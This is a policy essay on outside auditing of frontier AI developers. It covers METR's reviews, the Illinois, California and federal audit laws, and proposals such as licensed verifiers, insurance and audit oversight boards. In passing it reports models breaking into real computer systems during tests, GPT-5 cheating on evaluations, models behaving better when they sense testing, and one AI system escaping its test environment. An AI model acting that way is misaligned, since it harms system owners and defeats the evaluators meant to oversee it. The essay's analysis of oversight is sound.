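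Evaluators can fill some gaps more easily by asking the developer. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters that METR could not observe. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. But the answers help only if they are true, and METR had limited means to check them.

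Employees have the best access, but they may not look in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three incidents in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests and accidentally connected them to the internet. In August 2026, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

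Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's closer review of those found no further incidents of similar severity. No outside evaluator could have searched on that scale without the company's help. But Anthropic found the fourth incident partly because an outsider had asked for records. Using Claude to check Claude also has a drawback, since the reviewing model may overlook the same things as the models it is reviewing.

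An internal team has better access than anyone else, and a regulator has better access than a private evaluator. The AI Office can insist on documents that a company would rather withhold, while METR has to negotiate for them. But a regulator can have difficulty knowing what to ask for, which is one reason for it to hire evaluators who have worked inside such companies.

### Tests that don't measure what they claim to

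Scores on alignment tests may be accurate without showing that a model is safe. Cotra points out that AI companies report such scores, but that it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

Tests can also become too easy. Once a model completes nearly every task, the test can't measure how much more capable the next model is. According to the cybersecurity commentary on the risk report, this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of automated research, and the company had become less sure of its "low" rating for that risk. METR had the same problem with Mythos 5. Models can also cheat. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, which would have distorted the scores if nobody had noticed.

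Better access doesn't solve any of this. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR team at Anthropic, stressing that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures rather than confirm the results of tests the company selected.

Cotra goes further and doubts that "auditing" is the right model yet. An auditor needs definite claims to check, and she considers the companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to prove or disprove. Auditors of hiring tools face the same obstacle when there is no agreed standard, but there is much less agreement about what a standard for loss of control should contain. Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for new evidence.

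Neither a regulator nor a company's internal team is clearly better placed to choose the tests. The company's engineers know what they trained the model on, so they can best judge whether a test has lost its value, but they have little incentive to abandon one that makes the model look safe. A regulator could require every developer to run the same test and then compare the results. But if it wrote the test into law, developers could train their models for it, and the test would probably be out of date within a year or two.

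### Findings that go out of date

METR's review, published on 20 October, assessed the risk as of July. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had already published the safety documentation for Mythos 5.1. AI companies release new models so quickly that even a careful assessment can describe models their developer has already replaced.

Safeguards can also fail when no new model has been released. The August risk report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that help block dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. The company had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An outside evaluator who relied on the filters during those months would also have misjudged the risk.

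Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. For example, an auditor might write that a finding applies only while certain filters are on and the model has no new tools. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt new reviews.

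In its June progress report, METR (2026) concludes instead that evaluators should assess a whole company at regular intervals rather than each model on release. This suits the risk from models that a company uses internally, and gives evaluators time to understand the company's procedures. But a dangerous model could appear just after a review, so regular reviews would have to supplement checks on major new models.

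The EU's code combines elements of both approaches. Signatories must update their safety report when something important changes and, for their most capable models, generally at least every six months. The AI Office can therefore follow developments without repeating every test. Still, an internal team can keep up much more easily because it can test each change before release. A regulator contributes most by ensuring that the company runs these tests and reports the results.

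### Models that behave differently under test

A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, and then even a well-designed test will make it look safer than it is. Both the British institute and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they examined after the hacking incident, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, however, the two disagree about whether this was because Anthropic had improved its training or because the newer models were more aware of being tested.

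Company staff have the best chance of settling such a question, because they can compare behaviour in tests with records of real use. But they also have the most reason to want the answer to be better training. Anthropic's handling of the earlier break-ins shows the danger. The company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, raised the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. A regulator with a right to the same records would have no product to defend, but it would need enough skilled staff to interpret them.

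## What do American laws and bills require of outside auditors?

METR could examine Anthropic's models only because Anthropic agreed. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, though the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and have government-licensed assessors judge whether the biggest developers' safety rules are good enough. California has passed two laws on auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license them.

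The Illinois law and the federal bill both concern catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Biased rankings of job applicants don't meet this definition, so the maker of the hiring tool would have no duties under either.

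### California and New York: write a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. New York's RAISE Act has much the same core requirements. Developers must also publish information about their new models and report serious safety incidents. According to DLA Piper (2026), these two laws and the Illinois law are very similar in scope and substance, but differ notably on audits.

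These laws require more than ordinary self-assessment because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. But nobody has to approve that framework first, as Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would require, so a developer can comply by setting weak standards and meeting them.

The state must also find out for itself whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company then reports in a published summary that they did. No outsider has to look at the test logs, so officials might learn of a skipped test only from an employee or after an accident. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a response to this reliance on developers' self-reporting.

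### What Illinois requires

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". A company meets this definition if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

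Once a year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with one long section of the act. The auditor has to establish whether the company:

- has a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the risks from models it uses internally;
- follows that framework;
- published the required report when it released each new model;
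- sent the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use;
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

This is almost entirely a compliance audit. The framework has to describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, but the act doesn't set any, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's are strict enough. Another of the ten topics is how the company uses third parties to assess risk, which a developer could presumably cover by explaining that it seldom uses any.

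The rule on misleading statements may require more of an auditor. If a developer has announced that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the auditor has to examine the evidence to decide whether the announcement misled people. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a mistaken claim backed by decent evidence would not break the rule.

The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Lack of such authority was one of the weak points at Boeing. The lead auditor signs the report.

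The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor needs no licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although the field has few such standards. It doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

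### What the Illinois auditor and the public can see

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. There are good security reasons for these limits, but an auditor without notes will have trouble defending a finding that the developer disputes.

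The auditor gives the report to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company can remove trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. If the officials ask for more, the act entitles them only to a version with the same permitted redactions, so the state may be unable to check whether the company also removed information that was only embarrassing.

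Nor does the act require auditors to tell the state what they find. Boeing's representatives often had no such duty to the FAA either.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and breaking the company's own framework. These penalties are small for the companies covered, since $1 million is 0.2% of the smallest one's revenue. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a developer that skipped its first one would save money even if the state was certain to catch it. However, the bad publicity might cost the developer more than it saved, and a second missed audit could bring a $3 million penalty.

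The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing a statement with details such as their owners and contacts. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin a year later, so the first auditors may have only a few months of compliance to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so it is unclear when the first reports will appear.

### California regulates the auditors first

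Illinois created demand for auditors without specifying who is qualified. California did the opposite in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, chapters 178 and 179 of the statutes of 2026.

The enacted text of the second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider the auditors' technical expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards, and report the findings to the legislature.

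The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It has to consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

A designation under SB 813 is more like a quality mark than an assessor licence. The law doesn't require any AI company to hire an IVO or have an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

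Earlier versions of the bill offered companies a stronger reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, describes one in which private bodies would have certified AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. In the final law, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case. This is better for victims, who could otherwise have lost because of a mistaken certificate, but it gives companies less reason to hire an IVO. Legislators also dropped a proposed state AI commission, which some summaries of the law still mention.

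The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry and is closer to licensing. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct the AI audits the law covers without registering, according to the final legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give the agency information about themselves, pay an annual fee and display their registration number in advertisements. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case for enforcement. The digest mentions no test of competence, so registration may not show that an auditor is competent.

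Legislators also loosened the rules on auditors who change jobs. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while taking part in its audit. Someone who audits a developer soon after leaving it could still break the general ban on interests and relationships that would impair an auditor's independence, but the agency would have to decide that case by case.

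Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of third-party AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

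Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It would put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of the rules and divide the main developers into two tiers by size. It uses the same computing-power threshold as Illinois but measures companies' finances differently.

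| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, large developer | FRONTIER Act, very large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Revenue above $500 million last year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What does the outsider judge? | Whether the company followed its framework and the act's disclosure rules | Whether the company followed its framework | Whether the framework and the company's management of risk are adequate |
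| How often? | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who can do the work? | A competent third party | A competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| Who gets the report first? | The company | The company | The company and the Commerce Department together |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

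A company must pass both financial tests to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion in three years but earned only $4 billion would therefore stay in the lower tier, however capable its models were. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This could become a problem, because better training methods tend to reduce the computing power a given ability requires. If dangerous models fell below the thresholds as a result, only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them.

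The lower tier's audit follows the Illinois text closely, in places word for word. It is narrower in that it covers only the company's compliance with its own framework. It is stronger in that the auditor could question staff and examine systems as well as documents, and a company could owe up to $30 million in daily fines after a month without an auditor. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of the bill becoming law, so officials, rather than the auditor, would make some judgement in advance about what is adequate.

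Very large developers would need both the yearly compliance audit and an IVO. The IVO would assess the framework, the company's governance, and how the company monitors risks and responds to those it finds. Its work would cover models the company uses internally, as METR recommends.

### One company in both tiers

Suppose a developer called Larkspur has earned $3 billion over three years and spent $8 billion on AI development, which puts it in the lower tier. Its framework requires staff to test each new model with questions about making dangerous pathogens. If the model answers more than 60% correctly, Larkspur must add filters before release. The latest model scores 55%, and Larkspur releases it without filters.

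The auditor checks that staff ran the whole test, that they scored it correctly and that the right manager approved the release. All of this is in order, so the auditor reports that Larkspur complied. The auditor may privately think that 60% is far too high, but at this point the bill calls for recommendations on how the company can better comply with its framework, which sets the limit at 60%.

A year later, Larkspur's three-year totals have grown to $6 billion in revenue and $14 billion in spending. Larkspur is now in the upper tier and has 90 days to hire an IVO, provided that licensed IVOs have been available for at least a year. The IVO consults biologists, who believe that a model scoring 45% could already give a criminal serious help. It also finds that Larkspur's own staff use a more capable version with no filters. The IVO reports that the framework is inadequate and recommends a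 limit of 40%, with filters on the internal version too.

Larkspur and the Commerce Department receive this report at the same time. Larkspur cannot delay it or negotiate the wording before officials see it, whereas Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review. The bill then sets a timetable:

1. Within 14 days, Larkspur must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
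2. Within another seven days, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Larkspur must send the Under Secretary the framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing a report, but no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation. It leaves the Commerce Department to define when corrective action is compulsory. Until the department did so, Larkspur could probably keep the 60% limit, with an official record that its assessor considered its safety measures inadequate. If the IVO concluded that the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could consider an emergency order against the model.

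If new information showed that an earlier finding was no longer valid, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. These rules should help keep findings current, although an IVO could correct a finding only if it learned that something had changed.

### What "adequate" would mean

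An IVO would need some definition of acceptable risk. Under the bill, a company has done enough if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose Larkspur's model would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the catastrophe the IVO fears would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. The break-even chance is 2% ($20 billion ÷ $1 trillion).

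Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%. Even METR's October review of Anthropic offered only a best guess. Two careful IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions, and their estimates of the benefits would be just as debatable. Like Kaminski's quantitative model, the comparison tends to leave out whatever is hard to count, and it also ignores who gains and who loses. Larkspur and its customers would receive many of the benefits, while the victims of a catastrophe might never have used the model.

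The definition at least requires assessors to judge whether the model is too dangerous, and an IVO would have to give its reasons in a report that the government could read in full.

### How an IVO would gain and lose its licence

An applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown it was independent of the AI industry. The government would approve the assessors' methods without writing them. This is close to the theory of regulatory markets, in which licensed private bodies compete to supply oversight.

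The Commerce Department would also have to write rules on conflicts of interest. IVOs would report their funding sources and audit their own leaders and staff for ties to the industry. The official responsible for each assessment would certify that the IVO was free of conflicts. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill has no provision for the government to assign one.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

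- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan so far that it cannot do its job properly.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified do not achieve an acceptable level of risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

The fourth ground is unusual because an IVO could lose its licence for being wrong, even if it followed every procedure. In the PIP case, by comparison, TÜV Rheinland could argue that it had done what the law required. An IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry it out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also tempt them to protect themselves by listing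 every conceivable defect, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Other provisions protect IVOs. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its duties and the government's rules would be safe from such a claim. The IVO provisions also set fines for developers but none for IVOs. One argument for this immunity is that few firms would accept the work if one mistake could make them liable for a billion-dollar disaster. But it leaves IVOs with little reason to be careful other than the threat of losing their licence, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three IVOs.

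The bill allows for a possible shortage of IVOs. The duty to hire one would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If nobody qualified, upper-tier developers would have no IVO assessments, only the yearly compliance audit. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

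### Where the bill stands, and who supports it

The House referred HB 9925 to its energy and science committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to introduce them again.

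In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the bill's sponsors emphasise different things. Republican Scott Franklin stresses that the bill would spare start-ups by covering only a handful of companies. Republican Erin Houchin points to an AI system that had escaped from its developer's testing environment that week, and argues that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret. Democrat Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill "not perfect" but wants something that can pass.

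They also want one national standard in place of differing state rules. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies with customers in every state have an interest in a single standard, and Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as adding to a patchwork. But if a federal law with the bill's thresholds replaced the Illinois law, some developers would no longer need an audit. For example, a company with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $700 million on AI development in three years would need an audit under the Illinois law but not under the federal bill.

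Illinois already has a less drastic way to avoid duplication. Its officials can designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on audits, and a developer can then meet the state's requirements by complying with the federal ones.

OpenAI supports the federal bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company would almost certainly be in the upper tier, so it has endorsed the stricter kind of assessment for itself. A large developer can also afford the assessment more easily than a small one, and would benefit from a single set of rules.

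The safety group quoted by Roll Call in June thought the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors then revised it. Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, credits researchers and civil society groups with helping to improve it.

Germer (2026) raises a different objection in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*. He considers the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. This is a fair criticism of the audit provisions. They would give auditors access to a company's records and make companies keep the finished reports for years, but they don't specify what staff must write down when they decide to train or release a model. An auditor who arrives months later may find only the explanation that the company has since settled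 on. Even a company with good intentions can have trouble reconstructing events, as Anthropic did when its search for break-ins missed a set of test records. The Commerce Department could fix part of this by including record-keeping in its minimum requirements for frameworks.

### The White House accord

Some outside auditing should begin before any of these duties take effect. Six AI companies agreed in an accord with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before audits become compulsory in Illinois.

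A promise to hire an auditor specifies much less than a statute does. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract in December, before any audit had started. The auditor's task might be to check compliance with the company's framework, judge whether the framework is adequate, or test one model. The audit's value would also depend on whether the auditor could interview staff, whether the company could veto the report, and whether anyone outside the company would read it.

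Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes well beyond the Illinois audit in some of these respects, but no law would stop Anthropic from offering less access next year. Another company could pay for a short document review and also report that it had hired an external auditor.

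## Who should choose, pay and discipline the outside assessor?

Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord all let an AI developer choose and pay its own assessor. Some reformers would keep that arrangement but put a lenient assessor's licence or money at risk. Others would have someone other than the developer choose or pay the assessor.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to put the assessor's licence at risk. In *Regulatory Markets*, they propose that the government choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of the licence holders, which could write rules, monitor its clients and fine them. (Hadfield also listed OpenAI among her affiliations at the time.)

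For hiring software, the government might forbid unjustified gaps between different groups' selection rates. One private regulator might connect to the hiring tool and test a sample of its rankings every night, while another might send inspectors. The tool's maker could choose whichever was cheaper or less disruptive. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in monitoring technology, which they think governments are bad at developing. They also want elected governments to make the value judgements that the EU largely leaves to standards bodies.

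A maker that can choose its regulator may pick the most lenient one. In theory, licensing prevents this, because every licensed regulator must deliver the same outcome and can compete only on cost and convenience. A regulator that cheats could lose its licence, and its rivals have a reason to report it.

This works if the government can measure the outcome. Suppose it allows self-driving cars one injury per million miles, and the cars under one private regulator drive 100 million miles a year. At the allowed rate, the government should expect about 100 injuries a year. If lax rules double the rate, it will see about 200, far more than chance could explain.

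A regulator's record is a poor guide to its strictness when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the government allows each AI developer a 0.1% chance of causing one in any year, but a lenient regulator lets each of its five clients run a 1% chance. Over ten years, there is still a 60% chance that none of the five causes a catastrophe (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The lenient regulator will probably end the decade with more clients than a strict one and the same clean record.

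Officials would therefore have to test the regulators' methods. They could, for example, plant a model with a hidden flaw and see which regulators find it, much as Braithwaite's laboratory manager slipped in understrength drug samples.

The market for frontier AI may also be too small for a system of private regulators. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the government would save little work. They also concede that competition is hard to sustain when a field has only two or three companies. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's supervision of Boeing as warnings of what happens when governments neglect oversight.

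Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, which uses a similar model, expect reputation to help. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. He is probably right, but a developer can want a verifier that is fast, competent and easy to please. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model, relies more on the government's power to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice, though revocation might come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

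### Making insurers the assessors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make assessors risk their own money. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that verifiers who depend on developers for repeat business will grade leniently, as the rating agencies did. He adds that a government able to police such verifiers would have the expertise to do much of their work itself. That is a little overstated, because rechecking a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than doing them all.

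Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, set a premium and possibly make cover conditional on safety improvements. It would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client if it charged too much. The insurer could hire the same specialists as any other verifier, but they would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong.

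Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they demand honest testing. But AI can hurt people who never bought it, such as victims of a cyberattack or applicants rejected by the hiring tool.

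Insurance could also help keep assessments current. Policies would normally last a year and cover the developer's whole operation. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

It is less clear that insurers can do the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but couldn't make clients reduce it, because they lacked the means of verification. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that several insurers, including AIG, have asked American regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI mistakes.

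Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. They can charge more when they are unsure, which rewards developers for being open. If a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, Weil thinks the system is working properly. But a high premium may reflect the insurer's ignorance more than the danger the developer poses, and if every insurer refused coverage, compulsory insurance would become a ban that no legislature had voted for.

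Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement either. AIG had sold contracts that worked much like insurance on mortgage securities, and the American government had to rescue it in the same crisis that discredited the rating agencies. Weil accepts that insurers also need enough capital and good rules.

### Losses too large to insure

No insurer can pay for the worst catastrophes, so premiums will hardly reflect them. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 billion, and the developer's model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to society and would reduce the fair premium by $5 million. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the lower premium alone would not justify buying it.

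Weil concedes this and calls insurance the right tool only for losses that private capital can pay. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses can also reduce extreme ones, as better protection against model theft does. This overlap helps, but some dangers might not produce any ordinary claims before a catastrophe, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do great damage.

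He also suggests several ways to reach further:

- Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages for a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how this would give rivals a reason to monitor each other and share safety technology. It could also punish careful companies for a careless one's mistake.
- The government could cover losses above a limit, as it does for terrorism. Trout (2024) would have it charge developers according to their risk, which requires the expertise in pricing that insurers were supposed to supply. He notes that governments can't pay for existential disasters either.
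- Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that nearly happened. The developer would then pay while it still existed, but a court would have to estimate how near the miss was.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The money would be available when needed, but only up to the value of the bonds. For larger losses, Weil wants targeted public oversight, and he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

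### Assigning assessors and pooling their fees

A developer can't shop for a lenient assessor if someone else chooses the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help fund their work with industry fees. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing a client, as long as the clearinghouse ignored clients' complaints when assigning work.

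Voluntary fees are the weak point, because a company that expected a bad report could stay out and a large contributor could threaten to leave. Compulsory fees would prevent this but would need a law.

A public body can also choose badly. It might send an expert in hacking to assess a biological risk, or favour auditors whom politicians like. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 some evaluators faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Whoever ran the clearinghouse would have to decide whether such ties disqualify an assessor. The Federation itself worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence.

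Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would avoid some of this by having an independent non-profit run a common fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications and approve a list of evaluation methods. It would need to revise the list often, or assessors would have to use outdated tests.

Pooling fees without assigning assessors would achieve less. The developer could no longer withhold payment, but an assessor known for leniency would still get more work. The Gujarat experiment tested the two measures only together, so it can't show how well either works alone.

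### How the United States reformed financial auditing

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for supervising assessors whose clients still pay them. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so the firm could have lost both sources of income by auditing strictly.

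In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying their auditors but made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring them. The auditor can't sell the same client certain other services, such as designing its financial systems. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Firms must register with the board before auditing companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. They choose some audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals or cancel a registration. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies,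 pays for this, so the inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect.

The evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors who could face an inspection with others who could not because their governments refused to let the board's inspectors in. Auditors who could be inspected more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported weaknesses in a client's financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

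Many audits remain poor. Inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board partly targets risky audits, so these figures overstate the problem among audits in general.

Supervision also creates new opportunities for misconduct. KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review. Staff then rechecked the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this.

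Stricter rules can also shrink the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the reforms. Those firms tended to do worse work than the ones that stayed, so investors may have gained. But AI has far fewer assessors, so losing some could do more harm.

A similar board for AI could read assessors' notes, repeat some of their tests and punish assessors who ignored evidence. Its job would be harder at first, because financial auditors have detailed accounting standards and a century of practice behind them. A company that hides its losses also tends to run out of money eventually, and investigators can then look back at what the auditor missed.

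### Other work, rotation and future jobs

The Sarbanes-Oxley limits on what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit would be fairly easy to apply to AI. An assessor that also sells a developer security advice may end up checking its own recommendations, and it has more income to lose if it displeases the developer. But there are few experts in frontier AI, and a strict ban would force them to choose between helping developers fix problems and checking whether those problems have been fixed.

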